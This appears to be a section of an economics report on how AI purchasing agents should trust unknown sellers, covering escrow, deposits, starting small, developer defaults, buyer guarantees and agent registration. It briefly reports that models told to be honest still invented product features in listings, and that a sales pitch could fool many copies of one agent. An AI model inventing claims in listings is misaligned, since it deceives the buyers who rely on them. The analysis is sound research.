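The price of a purchase largely determines which safeguards are worth paying for. Suppose that 90% of sellers are honest and that the payoffs have the same proportions as in the trust game. A buyer then gains 25 cents from an honest $1 deal and $2,500 from an honest $10,000 deal, and loses the full price to a cheat. Without safeguards, the buyer loses an average of 10 cents per $1 purchase and $1,000 per $10,000 purchase to cheats, which is the most that any safeguard against fraud can save.

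| Safeguard | $1 purchase | $10,000 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow, with an evaluator that catches 90% of worthless work | Saves 9 cents, so the review must cost less than that | Saves $900, so a $50 review is well worth it |
| Ten test tasks | Each must cost less than 1 cent | Each can cost up to $100 |
| Deposit, if the seller has a 50% chance of being caught | Must be at least $1 | Must be at least $10,000 |
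| AgentValve | Costs 6 to 29 cents, probably too much | Cheap, but the network may not carry the payment |
| Spending limit | Nearly free | Nearly free if the buyer can pay in stages |

The evaluator's mistakes add to the cost of escrow. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 2% of good work, an honest seller loses an average of $200 per $10,000 sale and will probably raise its price to compensate. Even after that increase, escrow leaves the buyer several hundred dollars better off. On a $1 purchase, only an automatic check is likely to be cheap enough.

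A cheat in this game gains half the price more than an honest seller and has only a 50% chance of losing the deposit, so the deposit must equal the price to cancel out the gain. At 5% annual interest, tying up $10,000 for a week costs the seller about $10. That is cheap for a seller that has the $10,000, but the requirement shuts out small newcomers. A seller of $1 services can use one deposit for many sales, as long as the deposit covers all the buyers the seller could cheat before anyone notices.

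AgentValve's cost includes the payment and a positive report for a buyer with a direct link to the seller, at the prices Zhang and colleagues used. Longer routes cost more. The median link in their Ethereum-based network could carry only about $12, so a $10,000 payment would rarely have gone through.

For a single $1 purchase, the best protection is usually to cap the agent's possible loss at $1. If the agent expects to buy from the same seller a hundred times, a 50-cent check costs half a cent per purchase and may be worthwhile. For the $10,000 purchase, escrow with a competent evaluator is the best value in the table, and paying in ten stages of $1,000 would limit the loss further if each stage delivers something useful on its own.

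Hu and Rong likewise recommend stronger safeguards as the possible harm increases. The harm can be much larger than the price, so a $1 purchase that requires the agent to share a password or run a stranger's code can need as much care as the $10,000 one.

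## What default should an agent start from with a stranger?

An agent that knows nothing about a seller can refuse to deal, trust the seller fully, check everything, or start with a small order and place larger ones if the seller delivers. The best choice depends on how often the agent expects to buy from that seller again.

Suppose a normal order costs $64 and the payoffs have the same proportions as in the trust game. The buyer gains $16 from an honest seller, loses $64 to a cheat, and can pay $4 for a check. Suppose also that 70% of sellers are honest, cheats take the money at the first chance, and the buyer never returns to a seller that cheated. A buyer that starts small places a $1 order and doubles it after each delivery until it reaches $64. The table shows the buyer's average total gain from one newcomer.

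| Default | Buyer needs one order | Buyer needs twenty orders |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Trust fully | −$8.00 | $204.80 |
| Check everything | $7.20 | $166.80 |
| Start at $1 and double | −$0.13 | $167.53 |

For a single order, checking is the only approach that makes money. If the agent treats all twenty orders the same way, full trust earns the most, because one loss of $64 is small next to twenty gains of $16. Checking only the first order would earn even more, $220, but it wouldn't catch a seller that turns dishonest later.

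The table assumes that 70% of sellers stay honest whatever buyers do. If every buyer trusted fully, a seller could cheat one buyer, take a new name and get another $64 order straight away. It would make $48 each time, three times what an honest seller makes, so honest selling would soon disappear. Each buyer earns less by starting small than by trusting fully, but starting small makes this cheating much less profitable.

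### Why a slow start deters cheating

*Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) models communities where people meet strangers whose past they don't know, and can stay with a partner or leave. Some people are short-sighted and always cheat. The others care enough about the future to cooperate if cheating would lose them something. Partners begin with a testing phase and cooperate fully only afterwards.

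In a later paper, *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023), the same economists give the condition under which a partner has no reason to cheat at stage *t* of a relationship:

δ(*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*₀) ≥ (1 − δ)*g*ₜ

Here *g*ₜ is the extra gain from cheating now, and *V*ₜ₊₁ and *V*₀ are the average values per period of carrying on and of starting again with somebody new. The weight on the future, δ, is lower if people are impatient or the relationship may end for other reasons. When partners deal at full size from the first day, carrying on is worth no more than starting again, so the left side is zero and nothing deters cheating. A slow start lowers *V*₀ and punishes cheats by making them go through it again with a new partner.

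Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, describes these low early payoffs as a "bond" that partners pay to begin a relationship. She also points out that two new partners may prefer to skip the bond as long as everybody else still requires it. The buyer in the table has the same incentive, since full trust would earn it $37 more than starting small. But each buyer that skips the slow start harms other buyers by making it easier for cheats to begin again elsewhere. This externality is the opposite of the one in the usual argument.

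The presence of cheats can solve this problem. Ghosh and Ray (1996) found that short-sighted people make cooperation possible because they make new relationships risky. Partners who may be facing a cheat want to start small to protect themselves. The 2023 paper proves that when there are enough short-sighted people, the arrangement patient partners choose for themselves is also the best one available to patient people as a group. When there are too few, no stable arrangement of this kind exists.

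A simplified case with only one size of deal shows why. Suppose two cooperating partners earn 1 each per period, and cheating a cooperative partner earns 1.5. Somebody who cheats a new partner every period earns, on average, 1.5 times the share of people who cooperate. Once that share passes two thirds, constant cheating earns more than 1, the most an honest relationship can earn per period.

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) also supports starting small. In its model, partners who are unsure of each other's intentions choose the stakes together. Only one equilibrium meets a strong condition on renegotiation, and in it the partners start small.

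These models count against the general claim that agents left to themselves will be too wary, because the caution a buyer chooses for itself can also be what the market needs. But they assume that nobody has a record and that a cheat can find a new partner at once. The market needs less caution where new identities are hard to obtain or records are reliable.

Human traders behave roughly as the theory predicts. Ghosh and Ray's 2023 paper cites lenders in Pakistan who gave new clients a small "testing loan". It also cites rose exporters in Kenya who, when political violence forced them to cut deliveries, cut them less for clients they had supplied for longer.

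### When does a patient cheat still profit?

A patient cheat delivers honestly until the orders are large enough to be worth stealing. In the doubling example, such a seller fills six orders worth $1 to $32 and earns $15.75. On the first $64 order, it can take $48 instead of the $16 it would earn honestly, a gain of $32. It then has to start again at $1 under a new name, and over the next six orders it earns $80.25 less than if it had stayed honest.

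Cheating therefore loses money if the buyer was certain to keep coming back. The expected loss is smaller if the buyer might have left anyway. Ghosh and Ray's condition implies that, ignoring any discount for delay, honesty pays on $64 orders only if the buyer is at least 72% likely to return after each one. At 50%, a seller who cheats gains $32 now and gives up only $15 in expected future income. Since about half of the addresses in ASPERN's records paid only once, many real buyers may be less than 72% likely to return.

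A seller that is about to shut down has even less reason to stay honest. In Ghosh and Ray's model, partners who know when they will part never cooperate.

Doubling also puts the buyer at risk of a large loss. If the seller cheats on the first $64 order, the buyer ends up $48.25 behind, because it has made only $15.75 from that seller so far. The buyer can avoid this by raising its orders only as fast as its profits. It gains 25 cents per dollar spent, so if each order is 25% larger than the last, the next order is never more than $1 above its total profit from that seller. The buyer then loses at most $1 overall, whenever the seller cheats.

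| Buyer's schedule | Orders before the first $64 order | Gain each side gives up if the seller is honest | Buyer's largest overall loss | Chance of return needed to keep the seller honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $64 at once | 0 | $0 | $64 | No chance is high enough |
| Start at $1 and double | 6 | $80 | $48 | 72% |
| Start at $1 and add 25% each time | 19 | $236 | $1 | 67% |

The slower schedule protects the buyer much better but hardly changes the seller's incentives. Even if a cheat could never come back under a new name, honesty would be more profitable than cheating only if the buyer had at least a 67% chance of returning. The slower schedule also costs honest newcomers the profit on almost 15 full orders with each buyer. A buyer that needs only ten orders would never get beyond $8.

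A much faster schedule would be one $1 test followed by $64 orders. This exposes cheats who can't wait and costs each side only $15.75. But a patient seller would gain $32 by cheating and lose at most $15.75 by starting again, so it would cheat every time. How slowly an agent should raise the stakes therefore depends on whether it expects impatient or patient cheats.

### Inherited caution

A buyer also needs some belief about strangers before it has met any. People get part of theirs from their parents. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008) argue in *Alfred Marshall lecture* that parents tend to pass on too much caution. They wanted to explain why Italian towns that governed themselves in the Middle Ages still have more social capital than other towns over 500 years later.

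*Social Capital as Good Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2007) sets out the full model, in which each person has two chances to invest with a stranger. In one example, an honest stranger returns 1.5 times the investment and a cheat returns a tenth of it. People don't know whether they live in a society where 80% of strangers are honest or one where 10% are, but anyone who invests the first time finds out which.

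Someone who considers both opportunities to invest should invest if they think the society is at least 63% likely to be honest. Parents in the model care only about the first investment, because they have to help pay for their children's early mistakes, so they require a probability of at least 78%. A parent who puts it at 70% will teach the child to be more pessimistic, which keeps the child out of the market even though investing would be worthwhile over the child's lifetime.

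A child who never invests learns nothing and passes on the same pessimism. If people start out thinking both societies are equally likely, nobody ever invests, even if 80% of strangers are honest. Slightly raising the return from honest strangers, from 1.5 to 1.65, doesn't help, because the two thresholds only fall to 52% and 69%, which are still above one half.

A large temporary improvement can have permanent effects. Guiso and colleagues simulated 40 generations in a society where 80% of people were honest. When they raised the honest return from 1.5 to 2 for ten generations and then lowered it again, almost every family kept investing. When the increase lasted only three generations, 19% of families eventually stopped investing.

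The evidence that people inherit trust is better than the evidence that parents make their children more cautious. Guiso and colleagues used a German survey of 3,346 sons and daughters, as well as their parents. Their estimates imply that about 71% of children with two trusting parents said people can be trusted, compared with 40% of children with two distrusting parents. They take a negative constant in their equation as a sign that parents teach caution. But that constant describes only the children of two distrusting parents, and those children were more trusting than their parents.

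AI agents should escape this kind of trap more easily than people because they can make very small trades and trade repeatedly. Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model would learn the truth at once if they could do either. But they add that a rational cheat would stay honest on small trades and wait for a large one. An agent may therefore learn little from even a thousand three-cent purchases about how sellers would treat a $300 order.

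### Does a developer play the part of a parent?

An agent's developer shapes its first beliefs about strangers, partly through written instructions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, asks Claude to be courteous to other parties' agents as long as they are courteous too. Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it can treat them with suspicion once it is clear they mean harm. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust many of its defaults, and Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on work involving several AI models.

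An agent can be polite to a seller without putting money at risk, so courtesy is not trust in the economic sense. Anthropic's guidance on other agents doesn't specify how many strangers are likely to be honest, how much to risk on a first deal or how often to check. An agent has to get its expectations from other sources, including its training text. Kumar and colleagues found that a small number of documents could make a model more suspicious of strangers, so some agents may have learned a level of trust that nobody chose.

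OpenAI's published rules concentrate on limiting harm. *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* treats outside content as untrusted and describes measures that limit the damage if an attacker takes control of an agent. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions leave gaps, a model should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. An agent following this approach could still deal with strangers if it kept the possible loss small.

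Developers may be biased towards caution, like the parents in the model, because customers notice fraud more easily than missed offers. This is an inference from the parents' incentives, not a finding about AI companies. At least one developer, Anthropic, rejects the idea that caution has no downside. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith call the risk of too much caution "just as real" as the risk of harm.

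A developer also has information unavailable to parents in the model, who know only what they and their ancestors have learned. Anthropic, for example, says it can see patterns across many interactions. If some agents buy from newcomers and others don't, their developer can compare the results and correct the default for all of them, including those that never bought from a newcomer.

### One default for millions of agents

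Askell and Carlsmith describe Claude as in "an unusually repeated game" because it deals with so many people that one lie could damage trust in it everywhere. They make this point to explain why Claude should be honest, but it also applies to how Claude treats sellers. The conclusions drawn from it here are inferences from the trust game, since none of these sources measures how a shared default affects a market.

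A developer with many agents has more reason than a single buyer to let them try newcomers. In the earlier example, where a first purchase informs ten later buyers, the purchase was worthwhile for the first buyer alone only if at least 80% of sellers were honest. If one developer's agents make the first purchase and five of the ten later ones, and share what they learn, the first purchase is worthwhile for their principals as a group if at least 40% of sellers are honest.

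But the principal whose agent goes first bears the whole risk, while most of the benefit goes to the developer's other customers. An agent is supposed to act for its own principal, so a developer that wants it to take this risk should cover the losses, for instance from a fund that all customers pay into. Even then, the developer has no direct reason to consider what honest sellers gain or what buyers using rival agents learn.

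The main danger is that all agents make the same mistake. Suppose that 85% of sellers are honest, that buyers can't tell which ones, and that buying is worthwhile only if more than 80% are honest. If every agent estimates 78%, none will buy, and honest newcomers will sell nothing. If the estimates were instead spread evenly between 73% and 83%, the average would still be 78%, but 30% of agents would buy. Newcomers would make some sales, and the other agents could use the results to correct their estimates.

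A shared default can also be too trusting, which lets a cheat exploit it at scale. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a sales pitch that reliably fools one kind of agent, and the cheat makes 75 cents from each agent's first $1 order. The scheme breaks even after about 13,300 agents, so it isn't worth trying on a developer with fewer agents than that. With a million agents, it could bring in $750,000, even though no principal loses more than a dollar.

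The developer can respond by limiting the total amount its agents risk on a new seller. If together they can spend at most $500 before the first results are in, a cheat makes no more than $375 under each name. It would need 27 names to recover its $10,000, which would give the developer many chances to spot the pattern. However, an honest newcomer with a popular product would also reach the limit and have to wait.

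### Choices a developer still has to make

#### How much to risk at first

A first order should be small enough that a stranger can't profit by cheating and then starting again under a new identity. If a convincing new identity costs 10 cents, a stranger who makes 75 cents per dollar by cheating can't profit from first orders of 13 cents or less. In registries where identities and fake ratings cost less than a cent, no useful order is small enough, so the agent needs other protection.

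Starting with a small purchase suits data, computing time and other services that sellers can deliver in pieces. For goods that can't be split up, such as a laptop, an agent has to rely on checks, escrow or deposits, or buy from a seller it already knows.

#### How often to check

Random checks can keep a seller honest when the buyer may not return. In the doubling example, if the buyer has a 50% chance of returning, the prospect of larger orders keeps the seller honest on orders of up to $16. For $64 orders, the buyer also needs to check about 35% of them at random to make cheating unprofitable. At $4 a check, this costs the buyer an average of about $1.42 per order, or 9% of its gain. If the buyer is certain not to return, the required rate rises to two thirds, as in the one-off trust game.

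A seller is most tempted to cheat once orders stop growing, because it can no longer expect larger ones. A developer should therefore set a minimum rate that experience can't reduce to zero, and raise it for large orders and for buyers who seldom return.

#### How much to spend on newcomers

An agent that buys only when its estimate is high enough can get stuck like the pessimistic families in the model of Guiso and colleagues. A fixed budget for trying newcomers prevents this, whatever the agent believes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases of $1 and reserves 20 of them for newcomers. If only half the newcomers are honest, the agent loses $7.50 in total on the trials. Finding one reliable supplier that saves two cents on each of the other 980 purchases would gain it $19.60.

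Each agent's budget can be much smaller if the developer pools the results. The developer should also choose at random which agents try a newcomer and when, because a cheat that can recognise a trial can deliver perfectly during it and cheat afterwards.

#### What to do after a first failure

Halving the next order after a failure does little to deter cheating, because a seller that steals $64 gains $32 from the theft and loses only $8 on the next sale. A permanent ban may seem too harsh, though, since honest sellers sometimes fail too.

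Refunds can help separate the two cases. A seller that promptly returns the money has gained nothing, so the buyer can safely place another order at half the size. If the seller keeps the money, the buyer should cut the next order to $1 or stop buying from it. Ghosh and Ray's analysis suggests that this choice matters little when sellers can freely create new identities, because a banned seller can return as a stranger and start again at $1.

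After a bad purchase, an agent should also direct its response at the seller responsible. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is impossible in large groups where players sometimes defect at random and nobody can tell who did it, unless the players are extremely patient. They explain that players need to identify and punish defectors individually. An agent that becomes warier of every newcomer therefore does little to deter the seller who cheated it.

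A developer that shares failure reports among its agents has to protect sellers from false reports. If one complaint could cut a seller off from a million buyers, a rival would make a purchase just to file one. The agent that suffered the failure can act on it immediately, but the others should wait for evidence they can verify or for similar reports from several unrelated principals.

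## Is intervention needed, and who should intervene?

Even if agents trust strangers too little, intervention makes sense only if buyers, sellers and developers leave the problem unsolved and the remedy's drawbacks are smaller than the harm.

A subsidy for newcomers can easily fail this test. Suppose half of newcomers are honest, and ten later buyers can learn from one unchecked purchase whether a seller is honest. With the payoffs of the trust game, the first buyer loses 3 on average and the later buyers gain 10 in total, so a marketplace could do some good by paying the first buyer 3. But if the first buyer can check the seller for 0.5, it earns 0.5 on average by checking, so it will go first without a subsidy.

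A subsidy is more useful when a check costs 1.5. The buyer then loses 0.5 on average by checking, so it refuses the newcomer unless someone, such as the marketplace, covers the loss. Covering it costs the marketplace a sixth of what it would have to pay to subsidise an unchecked purchase. Subsidising the check also avoids rewarding cheats, who would make 6 from each subsidised unchecked purchase and could come back under new names.

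Sellers may even pay for the check themselves. An honest newcomer earns 2 per sale, so a check that costs 1.5 is worth buying if the published result brings in one extra sale. A cheat gains nothing by paying for a check it will fail. Elfenbein and McManus (2013), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that eBay's "top rated seller" badge in the UK helped sellers with short records the most. It also helped more in competitive markets and where few other sellers had it. But a seller needs some record to earn the badge, so it does little for a complete newcomer.

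The Mercatus Center's *How the Internet, the Sharing Economy, and Reputational Feedback Mechanisms* argues that online feedback solves the "lemons problem", the loss of honest trade that Akerlof described. That argument is reasonable for a marketplace that controls who can leave a review, but much weaker for an open registry like ERC-8004, where researchers flagged most reviewers as Sybil identities.

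### Who could act?

Five kinds of organisation could do something about trust between agents. They differ in their reach and in what they gain by acting.

| Who | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pool its agents' trials and checks | Gains little by helping rivals' agents or honest sellers |
| Marketplace | Test newcomers, refund buyers, ban cheats | Has no power over sales elsewhere |
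| Payment network | Identify sellers, hold or reverse payments | Sellers can take cryptocurrency instead |
| Insurer | Check a seller once for many buyers, charge riskier sellers more | One trick that fools many copies of an agent brings many claims at once |
| Government | Make somebody liable in every market | Court cases cost far more than most agents' purchases |

A marketplace has good reason to intervene, because a buyer who meets one bad seller may leave the whole site, as Nosko and Tadelis found on eBay. Nobody owns the open market where agents pay each other directly, so nobody there has the same incentive.

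Payment networks already do much of the work of identifying people. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, point out that an agent that pays through Stripe benefits from the identity checks that banks and card companies make. If it pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, there may be no identifiable person, company or legal system on the other side. The protection on a purchase can therefore depend heavily on how the agent pays, and rules that cover only cards would leave out cryptocurrency trade, where agents most often meet strangers.

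Insurers could spread losses that would hurt a single principal badly. In the trust game, if 90% of sellers are honest, cheats take an average of 0.8 from each unchecked purchase, so the premium would have to be at least that much. An insurer that checks sellers first could charge less. But insurance works best when losses are independent, which they won't be for agents that share a model.

### Guarantees work better when the cheat pays

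The best-known way for a marketplace to encourage trust is to refund buyers who get cheated. *Reputation and Regulations* (Hui et al., 2016) estimates that eBay's buyer protection raised total welfare (the combined gains of buyers, sellers and the platform) by 2.9%. Sellers' quality improved, and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. Buyers also became less willing to pay extra for a seller with a reputation badge.

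The Chinese marketplace Eachnet had the opposite experience. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied it in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*. At the time, Eachnet handled nearly 90% of China's online trade between consumers. In October 2001, it began refunding cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98% of sales in full. Eleven months later, it lowered the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100, so a cheated buyer who had paid 500 yuan could get 400 back, while one who had paid 100 got nothing. This let the researchers compare sales that had lost different amounts of protection.

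Where buyer protection was more generous, sellers got fewer positive reviews and more official warnings for bad conduct. Prices were also higher, a smaller share of listings ended in a sale, and there were fewer sellers and listings. Cai and colleagues explain this with a model in which protected buyers are willing to pay more, so sellers raise their prices. Higher prices attract all kinds of sellers, but especially cheats, and make cheating more profitable for existing sellers.

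The evidence is correlational and comes from a young, fast-growing market. Buyers who can claim a refund have more reason to complain, which might explain some of the extra warnings. That wouldn't explain the drop in positive reviews as easily, because Eachnet collected those reviews separately from refund claims.

Eachnet also paid the refunds itself, which may be why its guarantee did so badly. Buyers paid sellers outside the site, so Eachnet could not hold back the payment. It did not fine sellers when it warned them, and it made them leave only after three warnings.

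In the trust game, suppose a marketplace refunds every cheated buyer the full 8 and recovers the money from the cheat in a share *r* of cases. The cheat then earns 6 − 8*r* on average, while an honest seller earns 2, so honesty pays better once *r* passes 50%. Below that, cheating is more profitable and the marketplace is subsidizing it.

A guarantee can also stop buyers from checking. At 90% honesty, an unchecked purchase loses the buyer 0.8 on average to cheats, so a check that costs 0.5 is worthwhile. If the guarantee repays more than 3 of the 8 lost to a cheat, the average loss falls below 0.5, so the buyer does better to skip the check. Those checks kept cheating unprofitable, so whoever offers the guarantee has to do the checking instead or make cheats pay for the losses they cause.

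### Why moderate enforcement can be worse than weak enforcement

Courts can cause the same problem if they protect buyers well enough to make them careless but punish sellers too rarely to deter cheating. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) studied this with a game in *More Order with Less Law*. The first player can enter a contract or stay out, in which case both players get 50 cents. If the second player keeps the contract, both get $1.50. If the second player breaks it, a court may step in, which gives the first player the full $1.50 and leaves the second with $1.20. Otherwise, the second player gets $2.50 and the first gets 20 cents.

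A second player who cares only about money will break the contract unless the chance of enforcement is above 77%. A first player does better by entering the contract, even with a known cheat, once that chance is above 23%. Between 23% and 77%, first players have no reason to care whom they deal with, so cheats earn more than honest people and become more common. Below 23%, first players deal only with people they expect to be honest, so honest people earn more than cheats.

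Bohnet and colleagues tested this with 154 students. In five of the six sessions, the students changed partners every round. The table shows what happened to pairs in those sessions, first at three levels of enforcement and then in the last round. By then, everyone had played six rounds with a 10% chance of enforcement.

| Chance of enforcement | No deal | Cheating | Honest deal |
|---|---|---|---|
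| 10%, first three rounds | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| 50%, first three rounds | 7% | 63% | 30% |
| 90%, first three rounds | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| 10%, last round | 51% | 12% | 38% |

With moderate enforcement, almost everybody entered and most of them got cheated. After the chance of enforcement fell to 10%, the share of second players who kept their contracts rose gradually over six rounds, from 41% to 77%. In those rounds, 33 people switched from cheating to honesty, and none switched back.

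The result is a good reason to avoid intermediate enforcement, but not to prefer weak law. Under weak law, half of the first players still stayed out in the last round, and only 38% of pairs made an honest deal. Strong enforcement produced more than twice as many honest deals from the start, although it was tested in only one session of 28 students.

Weak enforcement is even less promising for AI agents. In the model, weak enforcement rewards honesty only because first players can tell who is honest. Bohnet and colleagues show that the result reverses when signs of honesty are too unreliable, because cheats then get enough contracts to earn more than honest people. Signs of honesty will often be this unreliable in an open market, since AI sellers can easily fake them.

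Moderate enforcement isn't always harmful either. Suppose a court in the trust game makes a seller who cheats pay the buyer 10, the value of the missing goods. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of having to pay passes 40%, but a buyer would deal with a known cheat only if that chance passed 80%. Between those two thresholds, sellers have a reason to behave well and buyers still have a reason to be careful. Anyone designing a guarantee or a legal remedy for agents can calculate these thresholds in advance.

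### Does law replace trust or support it?

In Dupont and Karpoff's model, a seller keeps its word if the legal penalties, lost business and guilt or disapproval from cheating would together outweigh the gain. Lost business and guilt may do little to restrain an AI agent with a disposable name, so deterring it would depend more on the law or a deposit.

Adding a legal penalty doesn't always increase a cheater's expected losses by the same amount. In the trust game, a seller gains 4 more by cheating than by honest dealing. Suppose it expects to lose 4.5 if it cheats, 1 in penalties and 3.5 in later sales, so it stays honest. If a new law raises the expected penalty to 2, buyers may care less about reputation, and the seller may put less effort into building one. If the value of its later sales then fell to 1.5, it would lose only 3.5 by cheating, and the new law would have led it to cheat.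 The smaller premium for eBay's badges shows that protection can reduce the value of a reputation, although honesty on eBay improved overall.

Law and other forces can also strengthen each other. Dupont and Karpoff cite Knack and Keefer's finding that norms of civic cooperation are stronger in countries that better protect contracts and property. They conclude that the research is mixed, and their model allows for both possibilities.

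An experiment gives a clearer example of law and trust working together. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) set up markets in which seven employers made offers to ten workers over 15 rounds. After accepting a wage, workers chose how much effort to put in. Beforehand, the researchers showed employers real results from earlier sessions in which workers had been either trustworthy or untrustworthy. This made some employers trusting and others wary.

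When wage promises weren't binding and everyone's identification number changed each round, the employers' trust made no difference. Employers broke their promises, and workers made little effort. When promises were binding, trusting employers offered higher wages and got more effort, but not enough to cover the extra cost, so they gradually cut their offers.

Trust had a large and lasting effect only when workers also kept the same number from round to round. Trusting employers offered high wages to workers who had performed well, and many of those workers put in more effort in return. Wary employers offered low wages from the start and didn't try to find out who would respond to higher ones. Better enforcement therefore greatly increased the gains from trade among trusting employers, but increased them little or not at all among wary ones.

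This suggests that lasting identities for AI agents may achieve little if developers leave their agents too suspicious to try anyone new. A more trusting default also won't help for long if sellers can keep changing their names. The experiment relied on workers who returned generosity even when it cost them, and nobody knows how many AI sellers would do that. Bartling and colleagues also found that strong enough enforcement can make trust unnecessary.

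### Can buyers reward honesty?

Buyers could pay honest sellers a bonus instead of punishing cheats. *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 90,000 players on a grid, each dealing only with its four nearest neighbours. An investor can hand over 1 unit, which triples on the way to its partner. The partner either keeps all 3 or returns a fixed share. An investor can also pay a little extra to give its partner a bonus for returning the money.

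When partners who returned money gave back 60%, honesty cost them 1.8, so it was profitable only if the bonus was larger than that. With a bonus of 2, every investor offered it and every partner returned the money. But when the bonus rose above 6, some investors stopped investing and trust declined.

Large bonuses failed because investors could benefit from bonuses they didn't pay. A generous bonus made partners honest, so nearby investors who didn't pay it earned slightly more than those who did. Others copied them, bonuses became rarer, and partners went back to keeping the money. For a similar reason, making the bonus cheaper to offer sometimes reduced trust.

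On the grid, investors who paid bonuses could form clusters and benefit from each other's payments. When anyone could meet anyone, bonuses didn't preserve trust, because investors who didn't pay bonuses always did better. An open market is much closer to the second case, so agents probably won't sustain such rewards by themselves.

A marketplace could charge every buyer a fee and pay the bonuses itself, which would stop buyers from leaving the payment to others. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. The bonus would have to be smaller than the fees on a sale, or sellers could profit by buying from themselves.

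### The case for making someone answerable

Guarantees and penalties both work better when somebody can find the seller. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that people take for granted the legal systems that identify them, such as birth registration and driving licences. Even private institutions like credit-rating agencies depend on these systems. AI agents have no comparable systems, and Hadfield and Koh, citing Chan and colleagues, argue that building them will be essential.

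Fisher and McCormack propose four layers of evidence: an identifiable human, the organisation that person acts for, a lasting record of the agreement and the law that governs it, and proof of what the agent may do. McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court, and Fisher runs a company called Integra Ledger. Both organisations could gain business if the proposal were widely adopted.

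Their strongest point is that agents need a shared record of their agreement that neither side can alter. Suppose two agents agree that a data feed will stay accurate for a month, and it fails after a week. If each agent kept its own version of the terms, an arbitrator would have no obvious way to decide which is right. The payment record proves only that money changed hands. A shared record would be useful even to two honest companies.

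Fisher and McCormack also argue that a cheat would have to defeat all four layers at once, which would make fraud expensive again. That seems too optimistic, because a cheat could pay somebody with genuine documents to register a company, or operate from a country where the buyer can't realistically sue. Identity makes it easier to recover money but doesn't guarantee it.

It is also unclear who should pay when an agent causes a loss. Fisher and McCormack list the company that built the agent, the company that deployed it and the user who configured it. Hadfield and Koh add that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they couldn't foresee or control. That gives a principal a possible defence whenever its agent does something surprising.

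The defence should get weaker as evidence builds up. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models instructed to be honest still invented product features in most of their listings. A company that lets such a model write its listings can hardly call the result unforeseeable. Liability does the most good when it falls on whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply. That is usually the seller when a listing is false, but it is more likely to be the developer when a known flaw makes every copy of a buying agent fall for the same trick.

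Hadfield and Koh also describe the possibility of treating agents as legal persons, like corporations, that people could sue directly. This would help victims only if the agent had money, so legal personhood would work much like a deposit, with the added expense of going to court.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a less drastic proposal by Werbach for tiers of registration. A basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. A standard one would also record the agent's purpose, who is responsible for it, what data it can use and how autonomous it is. Deployers would get legal protections in return, giving them a reason to register even if they didn't have to.

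Registration alone won't settle disputes over millions of tiny payments. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls for legislation combined with several layers of oversight that operate as fast as the agents do. It says this would make liability questions tractable but wouldn't answer them automatically.

### What have governments done so far?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative includes a concept paper on how to identify agents and establish what they may do. Fisher and McCormack describe it as the first authoritative government work on the subject. Standards of this kind could help companies recognise each other's agents, but they don't determine who pays when a purchase goes wrong.

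The European Union requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them, which *Law at the Speed of AI* describes as a first step towards registering agents. The requirement covers a narrow list of uses that includes recruitment but not ordinary shopping, so it could apply to an agent that selects people for jobs. Many sellers may also use the same registered system, so an entry in the register wouldn't tell a buyer who is behind a particular wallet.

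An older EU law, the eIDAS regulation, may be a better model. It recognises three levels of electronic signature. A typed name is enough for the simplest. A signature at the next level has to be linked to one signer who controls it, and one at the highest level has the legal force of a handwritten signature. Fisher and McCormack want to scale agents' identity checks in the same way, so that a two-dollar data request needs much less proof than a five-million-euro contract.

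### The case against compulsory registration

Registration burdens small sellers most. If it costs $50, a seller that makes one cent on each data request needs 5,000 sales to earn the fee back, while one that makes $16 per order needs only four. Requiring every seller to register could therefore shut out many of the newcomers that intervention is meant to help.

Exempting small sellers leaves a gap, because a large fraudulent seller can split its business among thousands of identities that each stay below the exemption limit. Regulators may have to accept that gap for purchases of a few cents, where spending caps already keep each buyer's loss small.

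Whoever controls how agents prove their identity can also decide which agents get to trade. Fisher and McCormack report that every major cloud platform has introduced its own identity system for agents within the past 18 months, with no common standard. If a marketplace accepted only one of these systems, the platform that owns it could charge high fees or turn away rivals' agents. Fisher and McCormack therefore want open systems in which several providers can supply the same proof of identity. They warn that the rules will otherwise be "written by whoever moves fastest."

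Buyers could lose privacy too. A company's purchases of data might reveal which firm it hopes to acquire, and a person's purchases might reveal an illness. The single pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed would help. But if courts could order the issuer to reveal who is behind a pseudonym, the issuer would have to keep a very sensitive list linking pseudonyms to people.

Governments might also set rules before they know what the market will look like. Payments on x402 collapsed during 2026, while Muse became the busiest shopping agent in Forter's data within a few months of its launch. A law written around either system could be out of date before it took effect.

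Regulation might even prolong distrust. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that countries where people trust each other less have much more regulation. This holds for several measures of trust, including trust in companies and political institutions, and for regulation of both product and labour markets. In the paper's model, distrust makes people demand regulation, and regulation discourages trust from forming. A country can therefore settle into either high trust with little regulation or low trust with heavy regulation. People in low-trust countries want more government intervention even though they know their government is corrupt.

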